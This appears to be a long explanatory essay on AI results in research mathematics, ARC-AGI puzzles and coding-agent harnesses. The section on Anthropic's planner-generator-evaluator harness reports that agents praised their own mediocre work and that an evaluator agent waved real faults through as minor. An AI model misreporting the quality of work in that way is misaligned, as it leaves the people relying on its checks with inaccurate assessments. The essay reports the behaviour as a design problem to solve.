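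By the end of 2025, anyone could download a model that reached the same level. *deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-Math-V2* (Willison, 2025) describes a specialist model from DeepSeek with 685 billion parameters. DeepSeek reported gold-level scores on the 2025 IMO and the 2024 Chinese olympiad, and a nearly perfect score on the 2024 Putnam. Although the model was trained specifically for proofs, it still used extra computation at answer time to achieve these scores.

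### Research problems with people and agents around the model

An olympiad problem has a known solution that a student can find in a few hours, while a research problem may have no short solution or may rest on a false conjecture. In 2026, OpenAI described several attempts at research mathematics in enough detail to show how much help the model had.

In February OpenAI tried a model that was still in training on First Proof, a set of research-level problems that mathematicians chose to test AI. OpenAI's *First Proof submissions* reports that staff sometimes suggested that the model retry strategies that had looked fruitful in earlier attempts. After hearing from experts, they asked it to expand or clarify parts of some proofs, and they passed work back and forth between the model and ChatGPT for checking and formatting. For some problems they chose the best of a few attempts themselves. The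 staff therefore did by hand much of what Huang and Yang's program did automatically.

People had a smaller part in the results OpenAI released in August. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, an internal version of its next model, Astra, found new results on ten open problems. The tokens for the solutions would have cost an average of about $200 per problem at the public price of another OpenAI model. People then used the same model to prepare the manuscripts, and it translated each argument into Lean.

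The next month's proof took far more computation. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down had been an open question for about 90 years. It was one of the Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that a flow can develop a singularity in finite time.

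The effort used 10,000 agents, according to Quanta Magazine. OpenAI steered groups of them towards different approaches and used Codex, its coding agent, to merge their insights. According to OpenAI figures quoted by Willison (2026), the agents found the proof about 88 hours after the first ones started, having sent 2.7 million messages and written about 130 billion tokens. Willison estimates that OpenAI's whole effort, which included other famous problems and used about 300 billion tokens, would have cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. At that rate, the Navier–Stokes proof would have cost about $6.5 million.

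OpenAI started this effort after hearing a rumour that someone had resolved two Millennium problems. It later realised that the rumour concerned work by Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic. They had spent almost a year on the problem, using Claude and Codex. OpenAI said that neither its researchers nor its agents saw this work before its release, but it could not rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. The rumour may also have mattered, because a team that believes a solution exists has good reason to continue a search it might otherwise abandon.

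Dividing thousands of agents among different approaches resembles a very large tree search in which each branch is a whole line of research. But OpenAI published no attempt by a single agent with the same amount of computation, so the result doesn't show whether the problem required dividing the work this way or only a stronger model and that much computation.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems. The company said that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*). OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average compute per result at roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking.

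Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, convert those three hours into very roughly 1 to 20 million tokens, or $100 to $1,000. The Navier–Stokes proof used at least 6,500 times as many tokens. They point out that their estimate rules out swarms of 10,000 agents for the typical October result. It doesn't rule out fewer parallel attempts, because it measures how much computation the system used, not how that computation was organised.

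These results are the strongest evidence in mathematics that a general model does not need a hand-designed procedure for each problem. Given a single request, the model had to choose an approach, test it and decide when to change course. Most of the results were also general proofs, and only 21% were counterexamples, which a search program can sometimes find by trying enough cases.

OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 open problems that professional mathematicians had failed to solve, and published results on 372 of them, or about 9%. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 as fully solved, which is about 6% of all the problems it tried, and another 27% as solved in special cases. These are remarkable figures for such hard problems. On the more than 3,600 others, a more elaborate set-up might have done better or might have made no difference.

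One of the best-known results concerns the Riemann hypothesis, which is about the zeros of the zeta function. These zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The zeros in question all lie in a vertical strip where the real part is between 0 and 1, and according to the hypothesis they are all exactly on the centre line. OpenAI's model proved that none has a real part above 7/8, which by symmetry also rules out real parts below 1/8. Earlier proofs had excluded only a region at each edge that narrows further up the strip. OpenAI said that its model's proof did not come from its standard procedure, and Leech and colleagues infer that it took far more than three hours of compute. In November, an Anthropic model proved the Riemann hypothesis itself.

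Outsiders can examine only part of how the October results came about. OpenAI published the prompts and summaries of the model's reasoning for ten proofs, but only a general description of the process for the rest. OpenAI withdrew three proofs within days and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for mathematics at this level.

### The Aaronson-Ambainis proof

A month later, the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) proved a conjecture about quantum computers that Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis had posed in 2009. It concerns how many times a computer must read its input, a long binary string, to answer a yes-or-no question. For some inputs with a rare hidden pattern, a quantum computer needs exponentially fewer reads than an ordinary one. The conjecture implies that quantum computers have no such advantage on most random inputs.

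The conjecture itself is about polynomials, because the probability that a quantum computer answers yes is a polynomial in the bits of the input. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) gives the example

f(x) = 0.1 + 0.5x₄ + 0.2x₁x₂ + 0.1x₃

A bit's influence is the squared change in f when that bit flips, averaged over all inputs. Flipping x₄ always changes f by 0.5, so its influence is 0.25. Flipping x₁ changes f by 0.2, but only when x₂ is 1, so its influence is 0.02. Aaronson and Ambainis conjectured that, however many bits there are, a polynomial with values between 0 and 1 always has a bit whose influence is at least a fixed power of v/d, where v is the polynomial's variance and d its degree. An ordinary computer can then predict the quantum computer's answer on most inputs by reading relatively few bits. Exponential savings in reads therefore require structure in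 the input (Swayne, 2026, *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups*).

PSI found the proof with a research system it had built internally, which ran instances of an Anthropic model not available to the public. The system had a complete proof on the third day. PSI then gave the system related open problems, and while working on them it improved the result twice.

This set-up lies between OpenAI's single prompts and its 10,000 agents. PSI built a system around another company's model and solved a problem that specialists had worked on for years, which is evidence in favour of scaffolds. The strength of that evidence depends on how well the same model would have done on the conjecture with a single prompt. The model was clearly strong, since Anthropic's own models were also solving famous problems in November.

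One of these was VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem. The determinant and the permanent are similar-looking formulas for an n × n grid of numbers. Short sequences of additions and multiplications can compute the determinant, and Leslie Valiant conjectured that none can compute the permanent. Aaronson (2026) reports in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that Anthropic released a proof on 23 November and OpenAI released another later the same day. Anthropic's proof shows that the number of operations needed to compute the permanent must grow at least as fast as exp(c · log^(4/3) n) for some constant c, while OpenAI's has the weaker exponent 5/4. The companies used different models and software, which suggests that the result did not depend on one particular set-up.

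### What Lean does after the search

AlphaProof used Lean at every step to determine which goals remained and which proofs to reinforce. In its research results, OpenAI mostly used Lean after the model already had an argument. After the agents found the Navier–Stokes proof, GPT-6 Astra spent 17 hours translating it into Lean and checking it. When OpenAI posted the October manuscripts, 42% of the problems had complete Lean certificates, and the company promised to add more as it obtained them. Lean may still be used in training such models, since a checked proof is a natural verifiable reward.

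Formally checking a proof after it is finished lets the model reason in any form. Nobody has to translate the problem into a formal language first, and the model can try a vague idea before making it precise. Once the proof passes the check, mathematicians can trust it without following hundreds of pages. Quanta Magazine attributes their confidence in the Navier–Stokes proof to the Lean check.

A Lean certificate guarantees that the proof establishes the formal statement. A person still has to confirm that this statement matches the original problem, but that is much less work than checking the proof. The paper on the zeta function is 199 pages long, but its Lean statement is only nine lines and uses the standard definition from Lean's mathematical library, so a mistake in the statement is unlikely.

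Lean also doesn't explain why a theorem is true. The October release included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture with a Lean certificate. The conjecture implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for many years and found the paper impossible to read without AI help. Moshkovitz had to ask Astra for basic properties of one construction, which it assembled from claims scattered across the paper.

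The Aaronson-Ambainis proof reached human readers sooner. Four Stanford researchers who had proved a special case in August studied the proof, sent comments to PSI and began writing a shorter version for experts. Aaronson (2026) writes in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* that the theorem itself was no great surprise, because most researchers had not believed in the quantum speedups it rules out.

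## ARC-AGI puzzles: program search against o3

A model can prepare for contest problems and olympiad mathematics by learning from the extensive writing about similar problems. In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet published a test meant to make such preparation useless. Each puzzle in the test, now called ARC-AGI, follows a different rule, which the solver has to work out from a few pairs of coloured grids.

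Hand-built methods led on these puzzles for five years, until an early version of OpenAI's o3 outscored them in December 2024. The organisers have since released two harder versions of the test. Language models did badly on all three versions at first, so the results on each can show what scaffolds added and how soon newer models caught up.

### A small example

In the puzzle below, digits stand for colours, 0 is the black background, and slashes separate the rows of a 3×3 grid.

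| | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| First example | 030 / 000 / 000 | 030 / 030 / 030 |
| Second example | 000 / 000 / 200 | 200 / 200 / 200 |
| Test | 000 / 004 / 000 | ? |

The coloured cell fills its whole column, so the answer is 004 / 004 / 004. The first example alone would also fit the colour running only downwards, but the second example rules this out because its coloured cell starts at the bottom.

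Real grids can have up to 30 rows and 30 columns, and a typical puzzle has three examples. The solver gets two attempts. The puzzles require only ideas that small children already have, such as objects and counting, and no language or factual knowledge. Two people who tried the original private test scored 97% and 98%.

Scores depend on which set of puzzles a system was tested on. Anyone can practise on the public sets. The organisers test commercial models on a semi-private set, whose puzzles are sent to the companies' servers, and offline systems on a private set. In the first version of ARC-AGI, these two sets had only 100 puzzles each, so a score near 50% has a margin of error of about ten points either way.

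### Program search before o3

Chollet thought language models would fail because they matched new situations to ones from their training and could not adapt to anything truly new. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) reports that GPT-3 solved none of the public evaluation puzzles. A program, by contrast, can combine familiar operations in a new way, and running it on a puzzle's examples shows at once whether it fits them. The difficulty is the number of possible programs. Even a small language with 100 grid operations allows 100 million sequences of four. Chollet therefore suggested using a neural network to guide the search.

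The winner of the first public contest, in 2020, solved 20% of the private set by trying combinations of hand-written operations, without a neural network. The best single entry of this kind later reached 40%. Together, all the 2020 entries would have solved 49%, which Chollet and colleagues took as a sign that many of the puzzles were too easy to solve by brute force.

In 2024 Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replaced the small language with Python and had GPT-4o write the programs. *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o* describes the method:

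1. A prompt with worked examples of careful step-by-step reasoning asks GPT-4o for a program that carries out the rule.
2. GPT-4o writes about 8,000 programs for each puzzle.
3. The scaffold runs them on the example pairs, much as o1-ioi's pipeline ran contest programs on the public tests.
4. GPT-4o tries to repair the most promising failures.
5. The scaffold picks among the programs by how well they reproduce the examples, and runs its choice on the test grid.

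Greenblatt reported 50% on the public test set. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the contest, ran its own check with 2,048 programs per puzzle and reported that the method scored 43% on the semi-private set. GPT-4o scored 5% on that set with a single direct answer. Jeremy Berman built on Greenblatt's work with an evolutionary search around Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and raised that model's score from 14% to 53.6%.

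Other teams used test-time training. For each puzzle, their software made variants of the examples (for instance, by rotating the grids), trained a copy of a language model on them, and had the copy predict the answer grid directly. AlphaProof similarly trained on variants of a single olympiad problem. According to Chollet and colleagues, no system that predicted grids with fixed weights scored above 11%, while the best system with test-time training passed 50%.

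### o3-preview's two scores

On 20 December 2024, ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reported tests of an early version of o3, now known as o3-preview. At OpenAI's request, ARC Prize tested it with 6 and with 1,024 samples per puzzle. The o3-preview costs below are ARC Prize's later estimates, based on the public price of o3-pro.

| System | Test set | Score | Cost of the run |
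|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Greenblatt's program sampling | Semi-private | 43% | Limit of $10,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Berman's search | Semi-private | 53.6% | Limit of $10,000 |
| The ARChitects, test-time training | Private | 53.5% | Limit of about $10 |
| o3-preview, 6 samples | Semi-private | 75.7% | $2,680 |
| o3-preview, 1,024 samples | Semi-private | 87.5% | $456,000 |

With six samples, o3-preview beat the best scaffold on the same puzzles by 22 points and stayed within the same spending limit. The 1,024-sample run was expensive, at $4,560 per puzzle compared with about $5 for a person. But Chollet and colleagues had just estimated that a method like Greenblatt's would also be expensive, needing 100 million programs per puzzle and several million dollars in all to reach 85%.

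The comparison is weak evidence of which method is better for a given model, because nobody ran Greenblatt's search with o3-preview. OpenAI had also trained o3-preview on 75% of the public training puzzles. These were not the test puzzles, and many contest teams had trained on similar material, but a general-purpose model without that training, which ARC Prize had not tested, might have scored lower.

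The 1,024-sample score also required a procedure outside the chain of thought to reduce 1,024 attempts to at most two answers. ARC Prize didn't explain in its post how that procedure worked. Dividing the token counts by the number of samples gives about 56,000 tokens per sample at both settings, so the extra money paid for more attempts, not longer ones.

In the same post, Chollet speculated that o3 was a form of program search. On this view, a chain of thought is a program in ordinary language, and o3 searches among possible chains, perhaps as AlphaZero searches among moves, with a second model judging them. He guessed this partly because a single puzzle could take tens of millions of tokens, but 1,024 separate samples of 56,000 tokens each would account for that without any tree search. A month later, DeepSeek roughly matched o1 in mathematics without tree search or a model grading each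 step. That result removes much of the reason to assume a hidden search in o3-preview, though it doesn't settle how o3-preview worked.

OpenAI confirmed to ARC Prize that the o3 it released in April 2025 was a different model from the preview, so the preview's scores don't apply to the released version.

### ARC-AGI-2 and the refinement loops

ARC-AGI-2 appeared in March 2025 with the same format and more complex rules. At least two untrained people had solved each puzzle. The winning contest entry that year, which again used test-time training, scored only 24% on the private set, at $0.20 per puzzle.

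*ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) names the refinement loop as the main idea of 2025. In one common form, a model writes many candidate programs, then the scaffold tests them on the example pairs and turns the errors into feedback for the next attempt. The cycle repeats until a program reproduces every example. Berman's version evolved rules written in ordinary language, while another entrant, Eric Pang, used Python and built up a library of useful functions.

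The startup Poetiq put a loop of this kind around commercial models. Gemini 3 Pro alone scored 31% at $0.81 per puzzle. With Poetiq's loop it scored 54% at $31, a result ARC Prize verified. The loop helped a model that already had reasoning training, but it cost 38 times as much. A fairer test would have given Gemini alone $31 per puzzle, for example by sampling 38 answers and taking a vote. Poetiq reported a similar score with Claude Opus 4.5 at about $60 per puzzle. Without a loop, that model scored 37.6% at $2.20, according to Adaline Labs' *ARC-AGI In 2026*.

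Chollet and colleagues expected AI companies to build such loops into their own products, and newer models soon passed Poetiq's score. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI*, a survey from March 2026, lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 68.8% and Gemini 3 Deep Think at 84.6%. Opus 4.6 is the better example of a model catching up with a scaffold, because Deep Think's parallel attempts already serve some of the same functions as the scaffold. The survey gives no costs for these runs, so it doesn't establish whether the newer models were also cheaper than Poetiq's loop.

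Part of the rise may come from familiarity with the test. While checking Gemini 3 Deep Think, the organisers gave it grids of digits without mentioning ARC or its colours. The model's reasoning still referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours ARC assigns to those digits. Chollet and colleagues conclude that the training data contained a good deal of ARC material, though they can't say how much this helped.

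Hand-built systems remained useful where hardware was limited. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that contest entries had to run offline on a few processors, and that the winner scored 91.25% on the private set, up from 24% a year earlier. Another entry, described in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026), used an open model compressed to fit on four processors. Several copies of the model wrote and tested programs separately, and a further agent inspected and revised their answers. The best run scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard in twelve hours. Frieder attributes the result to a combination of many small design and training choices. One of the submitted versions used weights from further reinforcement learning.

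The older kind of search is also still in use. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (2026) describes a search program with no neural network that solves 13.33% of the public evaluation puzzles for $0.000035 each. Combined with the 2025 contest winner, it scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard. No language model competes with it at that price, although its accuracy is far lower.

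### ARC-AGI-3 and the question of memory

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaces the grid pairs with small games whose controls, rules and goal the player must discover by acting. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the score compares the number of actions a system takes on each level with the number people needed, so solving a level by blind trial and error earns little.

Leading models scored below 1% at first, according to the technology site Noqta. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes a typical failure in which Opus cleared the first level of a game with a wrong idea of the rules that happened to work there. The second level required matching and pushing shapes, but Opus kept clicking on targets to fill them and never recovered.

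The organisers excluded hand-made harnesses from the official ranking. According to The Decoder, one reason was that Claude Opus 4.6, using a harness designed for a particular game, scored 97.1% on that game and 0% on an unfamiliar one. The high score mostly reflects how well the engineers understood the game.

Harness builders can instead post their results on a separate community list. In July 2026, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* listed a system called Tycho with a score of 100% on the public games, at a cost of $2,986. Tycho keeps one continuous conversation per game and can have a second agent write a working simulation of the rules, which it tests against what it has seen. Scores on this list are self-reported, and anyone can study the public games in advance.

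The official set-up also affected scores. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) found that the set-up deleted a model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages when the record grew too long. GPT-5.6 Sol therefore had to work out the game again at each move. OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized the oldest messages instead of dropping them, a technique called compaction. The score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model used about a sixth as many output tokens.

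ARC Prize now reports results under two setups. Its Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes, while its Provider Adapter adds the model developer's own methods for keeping reasoning and summarising. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize gives the model's scores and total costs under both setups on the semi-private games.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
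|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

At maximum effort, the adapter added 36 points and cut the cost by a third. This is the best-controlled comparison on any version of ARC-AGI, and it favours the scaffold. But the adapter contains no advice about games and no search procedure. OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning in view, so the Standard harness removes reasoning the model had learned to rely on. Coverage of the launch often compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the two scores came from different harnesses.

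The choice of harness can also change which model scores highest. Faisal reports that in the results ARC Prize published on 4 December 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the adapter and 70.3% without it, while Gemini 4 Argon fell from 97.5% to 49.8%. Claude Fable 5.2 led under the Standard harness with 81.2%. Faisal gives no costs, so we can't tell which model offers the best value.

On the first two versions of ARC-AGI, a scaffold led for a few weeks or months before a newer model outscored it with less help. Only o3-preview's six-sample run shows this within a known spending limit. On ARC-AGI-3, Astra approached a perfect score without a scaffold that supplied a strategy for playing, which fits the pattern unless memory counts as part of the scaffold.

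Program search returned in another of Astra's runs, this time as the model's own work. ARC Prize tested Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, which let it write and run code. In a maze game with guards, Astra wrote a program to find routes, then added one for combat and one to predict the patrols. It used another to check its predictions against what happened on screen.

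## Coding agents: how much the software around the model still matters

A model can solve a puzzle or prove a theorem entirely in its chain of thought. Fixing a bug in a large program also requires finding the right files, changing them and running tests, so every coding agent needs some software, called a harness, to carry out those actions and return the results. Researchers disagree about how much the harness's design affects the outcome.

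The usual test is SWE-bench, a collection of real bug reports and feature requests from open-source Python projects. The agent gets the report and the project's code and writes a patch that must pass tests it cannot see. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 of these tasks that software developers checked by hand.

### ReAct, SWE-agent and Agentless

Most coding agents run a loop that Shunyu Yao and colleagues introduced in *ReAct* (2022), before their work on Tree of Thoughts. The model writes some reasoning and then an action, such as a search. The harness carries out the action and adds the result, called an observation, to the prompt. Suppose a user reports that a calendar program crashes on 29 February:

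1. The model reasons that the fault probably lies in the code that adds a year to a date, and searches the project for it.
2. The harness returns two matching functions.
3. The model opens the first and sees that it changes only the year, which can produce 29 February 2025, a date that doesn't exist.
4. The model edits the function and runs the tests. One fails, and the model uses the error message to correct its edit.

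Without acting, the model could have guessed the cause, but it could not have found the function or learned that its first edit was wrong. In 2022, ReAct used hand-written prompts with only one or two worked examples, yet it beat earlier agents trained by imitation or reinforcement learning by 34 percentage points in a simulated household and 10 on a simulated shopping site.

SWE-agent (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) kept the loop and redesigned the actions. Its developers reasoned that language models need tools made for them, much as programmers use specialised editors. One command showed a file 100 lines at a time, and another rejected edits with syntax errors. With GPT-4 Turbo, SWE-agent solved 12.5% of the full SWE-bench, compared with 3.8% for the best earlier system, which had no such loop. On a subset of 300 tasks, the same model solved 18% with the special commands and 11% with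 an ordinary command line.

Agentless (Xia, Deng and colleagues, 2024) replaced the loop, in which the model decides what to do next, with three fixed stages. The model first narrows the problem down from files to functions to lines, then writes several candidate patches. Finally, the program runs tests on the patches and chooses one by vote. With GPT-4o, this pipeline solved 32% of the 300 tasks, more than any open-source agent at the time, for about $0.70 each. Models in 2024 evidently chose their own actions so poorly that taking the choice away helped.

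OpenAI and DeepSeek both used Agentless to test their early reasoning models on SWE-bench Verified. R1 scored 49.2%, and DeepSeek-V3, which shares R1's base model but lacks its reasoning training, scored 42.0%. Because both models used the same pipeline, the gap of 7.2 points, or 36 tasks, is a reasonable estimate of what R1's extra training added in that setting. It may understate the value of reasoning in general, since Agentless leaves a model little to decide and DeepSeek had done little reinforcement learning on software tasks. Both scores depend on the hand-built pipeline as well as the model, so they don't show that reasoning models had made such pipelines unnecessary.

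### A harness with only a command line

The SWE-agent team later built mini-SWE-agent, which drops the special commands and gives the model only bash, a standard command line, in a plain ReAct loop. SWE-bench uses it for a separate leaderboard so that differences in scores reflect the models and not the harnesses.

A harness this simple is also a good baseline. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) compared it with two full products, Anthropic's Claude Code and the open-source OpenCode. Both add tools for searching and editing files, long instructions, and automatic summaries of conversations that grow too long. The table gives pass rates on the easier part of SWE-bench Verified, using 445 tasks for most models and 391 for Claude Opus 5.5. Where a cell has two figures, they come from two runs of the same set-up.

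| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Claude Code | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 93.1% | 95.1% | 93.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 82.7%, 80.9% | 82.7%, 84.0% | 82.9%, 84.3% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 79.3% | 78.2% | 70.1% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 71.5%, 70.3% | 69.7% | 66.6% |

Averaged over the four models, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differ by 0.2 points, with a 90% interval from −0.9 to +1.2. Opus 5.5 has little room to improve on these tasks, but the 45 hardest tasks in the benchmark show the same pattern. Opus solved 36 or 37 of them in Claude Code, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode.

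Liu and Han also removed Claude Code's editing tools in one test and its command line in another, and in a third they used a version from a year earlier. Each time, Claude Opus 5's total on the hard set was within one task of its usual result. Either kind of tool was enough, presumably because the model could use it to do the other's job.

In 2024, GPT-4 Turbo solved about 60% more tasks with special commands than with a plain command line. That advantage has disappeared for these newer models. The most likely reason is that developers now train models to work in a command line, although nobody has tested both generations in the same two harnesses.

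### Noam Brown's case against harnesses

OpenAI's Noam Brown had predicted this kind of result in a June 2025 interview, Latent Space's *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*. He said engineers had put a great deal of work into systems that called GPT-4o many times to get it to reason. Reasoning models then did the same job from a plain question, and the extra structure often made them worse. He expected the scaffolds people were building around reasoning models to become unnecessary too, and advised developers not to spend six months on something a new model might replace.

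Brown called harnesses a crutch and said that "the ideal harness is no harness". As an example, he cited developers who were using elaborate harnesses to test models on the video game Pokémon. He preferred to give o3 the game with no harness, accept that it wouldn't get far, and wait for better general models.

He still thought engineers could give a model tools, as long as they didn't prescribe how it used them. For example, he thought it reasonable to give a game-playing model a way to check whether a move is legal and let the model choose when to use it. He objected to letting a model take back an illegal move, because a robot that breaks something cannot undo it. He also made an exception for reinforcement fine-tuning, in which a company trains a model further on the company's own tasks, because the company can reuse the data when a better model arrives.

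### Anthropic's planner, generator and evaluator

Engineers at Anthropic found some harness components becoming unnecessary while others stayed useful. In *Harness design for long-running application development* (March 2026), the company's Prithvi Rajasekaran describes a harness that builds whole applications from a short request. It used three agents:

- The planner expanded the request into a full specification, without prescribing technical details that might turn out to be wrong.
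- The generator wrote the program in stages called sprints, one feature at a time.
- The evaluator clicked through the running program like a user, tested it against criteria the two agents had agreed before the sprint, and sent it back if it failed.

Rajasekaran separated the evaluator from the generator because agents tended to praise their own work, even when it was plainly mediocre. The evaluator was also lenient at first. It would find a real fault, rationalize it as minor, and approve the program. Making it stricter took several rounds of comparing its judgements with Rajasekaran's and rewriting its prompt, but this was much easier than making the generator critical of its own work.

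He tested the harness with Claude Opus 4.5 and a one-sentence request to build a program for making retro video games. A single agent took 20 minutes and cost $9. Its program looked right, but characters in the game did not respond to the controls. The full harness took six hours and cost $200. It produced a richer program with a game that worked.

This comparison rests on one request, and the person who built the harness judged the results. The harness also cost 22 times as much as the single agent, and Rajasekaran did not try letting the single agent spend $200, for example by continuing to test and repair its own program. The evaluator still found specific faults that a user would notice, including a fill tool that placed tiles only at the two ends of a selected area.

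When Claude Opus 4.6 came out, Rajasekaran removed the harness's parts one at a time. The sprints were unnecessary because the new model could build for more than two hours without having its work divided. He kept the planner because the generator attempted a less ambitious program without it. He also kept the evaluator, but moved it from the end of each sprint to the end of a complete build.

The simplified harness then built a music-production program in 3 hours 50 minutes for $124.70. The planner cost 46 cents, the three rounds of evaluation about $10, and acting on the evaluator's feedback another $43, so evaluation and repairs made up over 40% of the bill. In the first round, the evaluator found that users could not move audio clips along the timeline, which the specification required. Because this was a different program from the first, the lower cost doesn't measure how much removing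 sprints saved.

Rajasekaran concluded that an evaluator is worth its cost when the model can't do a task reliably by itself, and that the set of such tasks changes with each model. Unlike Brown, he expects better models to make new and more ambitious harnesses possible as old components become unnecessary.

### Measurements with the model held fixed

Several studies in 2026 ran the same model in different harnesses. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) tested two models in three open-source harnesses on 50 command-line tasks. Qwen 3.6 Plus solved 48% in Goose and 50% in both OpenCode and OpenHands. MiniMax M2.5 solved 38% in Goose and 46% in the other two. With so few tasks, even the eight-point difference has a 95% interval from 0 to 18 points.

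The harnesses differed more in how they failed. Goose usually stopped when it was stuck, while OpenHands more often submitted a wrong solution or ran out of turns, and OpenCode ran out of time. These patterns were similar for both models. They matter because users have to check a plausible wrong answer more carefully than an admission of failure.

Vats and Golev also report that OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose. Part of that gap may come from differences in how the harnesses count tokens, which Vats and Golev list as a possible cause. For Qwen, Goose's figures work out to roughly 750 tokens per turn, which seems too low for a program that sends the model a growing conversation every turn. Arjmandi (2026) had to correct an earlier version of *Harness or Model?* because some harnesses include reused tokens in their input count and others do not.

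Studies that calculate costs from a common price list find smaller gaps. Liu and Han found that the most expensive harness cost 3% to 300% more per task than the cheapest, depending on the model. Runta's *Introducing FrontierHarness Eval v1.1*, a vendor's comparison of 22 harnesses with five models, puts the difference at 80% to 400%.

A harness with a shorter prompt isn't always cheaper. Claude Code sends about 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions with every step, and mini-SWE-agent sends about 800. With GLM-5.3-Flash, Claude Code was the most expensive of the three harnesses, costing three times as much per solved task as OpenCode. But DeepSeek-V4-Flash took 141 steps per task in mini-SWE-agent and 104 in Claude Code. Each step added to the conversation the harness had to resend, so mini-SWE-agent, the simplest harness, used the most tokens.

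Arjmandi tested the common belief that a model works best in its own developer's harness. The 80 tasks came from private company code and from contests held after the models' training data ended, so the models are unlikely to have seen them. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 48.8% in Anthropic's harness and 50.0% in a neutral one. GPT-5.5 solved 55.6% in OpenAI's harness and 54.4% in the neutral one. Neither difference is distinguishable from zero.

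The average for Opus combines two larger differences in opposite directions. Anthropic's harness was 9 points worse on the company code and almost 24 points better on the contest problems. Arjmandi split the tasks this way only after seeing the results, and there were just 19 contest problems, so the pattern needs a new test.

Ramp, a financial software company, compared developers' own harnesses with one that offers only a command line. The blog post *Smart models probably don't need their own harness* (micjm, 2026) reproduces the largest and smallest losses and compares them with a general index of model ability.

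| Model | Ability index | Own harness | Command line only | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 21 | 52.4% | 42.6% | −9.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 42 | 70.4% | 60.6% | −9.8 |
| Grok 4.7 | 35 | 64.4% | 55.4% | −9.0 |
| Muse Wonder | 41 | 58.6% | 57.8% | −0.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 62 | 73.4% | 73.0% | −0.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 52 | 67.8% | 71.2% | +3.4 |

The two Claude models have the highest ability scores in the table, and each either lost almost nothing or gained points. From this, micjm suggests that stronger models depend less on their own harness. Across all 13 models, the trend has a p-value of 0.051 and explains about 30% of the variation, so it is suggestive at best. GPT-6.1 Terra and Muse Wonder have nearly equal ability scores, yet one lost 9.8 points and the other 0.8. Who trained a model, and in what harness, could matter as much as its ability.

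### Comparing a new harness with a rerun

An agent can solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next with nothing changed. Liu and Han cite an earlier study in which ten runs of one set-up on SWE-bench Verified differed by up to six points. Most comparisons of harnesses use a single run of each, so they can't separate the harness's effect from this variation.

Liu and Han therefore ran many of their set-ups twice and counted how many tasks changed between pass and fail. On the 45 hardest tasks, a typical rerun changed 13% of the outcomes. Switching to another harness also changed 13%, while switching to another model changed 26%. The files the agent edited followed the same pattern, overlapping about as much after a change of harness as after a rerun.

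The DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash results show how a single run can mislead. In the first run on the larger set of tasks, the model's three harnesses scored within 0.2 points of one another. In the second, mini-SWE-agent was 3.4 points behind OpenCode, a gap that would have been statistically significant if this had been the only run. Over both runs, the gap was 1.8 points and not significant.

Liu and Han estimate that a test with 445 tasks can reliably detect a difference of about five points, and that one with 45 tasks cannot reliably detect a difference of any size. Ramp's scores are all multiples of 0.2 points, which would fit 500 attempts per model. If Ramp did run that many, the losses of nine points or more are probably real, and the gain for Opus 5.5 may well be due to chance. Liu and Han found a difference of about two points in the opposite direction for the same model.

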